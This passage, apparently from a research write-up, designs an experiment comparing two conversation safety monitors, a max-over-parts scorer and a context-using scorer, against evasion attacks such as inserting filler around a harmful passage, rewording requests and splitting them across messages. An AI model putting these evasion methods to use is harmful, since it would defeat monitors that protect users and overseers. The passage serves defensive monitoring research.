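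To measure the effect of the constraint, researchers would compare two monitors that share training data and a model for scoring parts of a conversation. One would score each part in isolation and take the maximum, and the other could use context freely. Both would have the same false positive rate on whole conversations. The attacks should include adding filler before, after and inside the harmful passage, rewording the request, and splitting it across messages. The monitor that takes the maximum should do better against filler in separate messages. Most of the remaining successful attacks would probably use rewording or splitting, and the monitor that uses context has a better chance of catching a split request.
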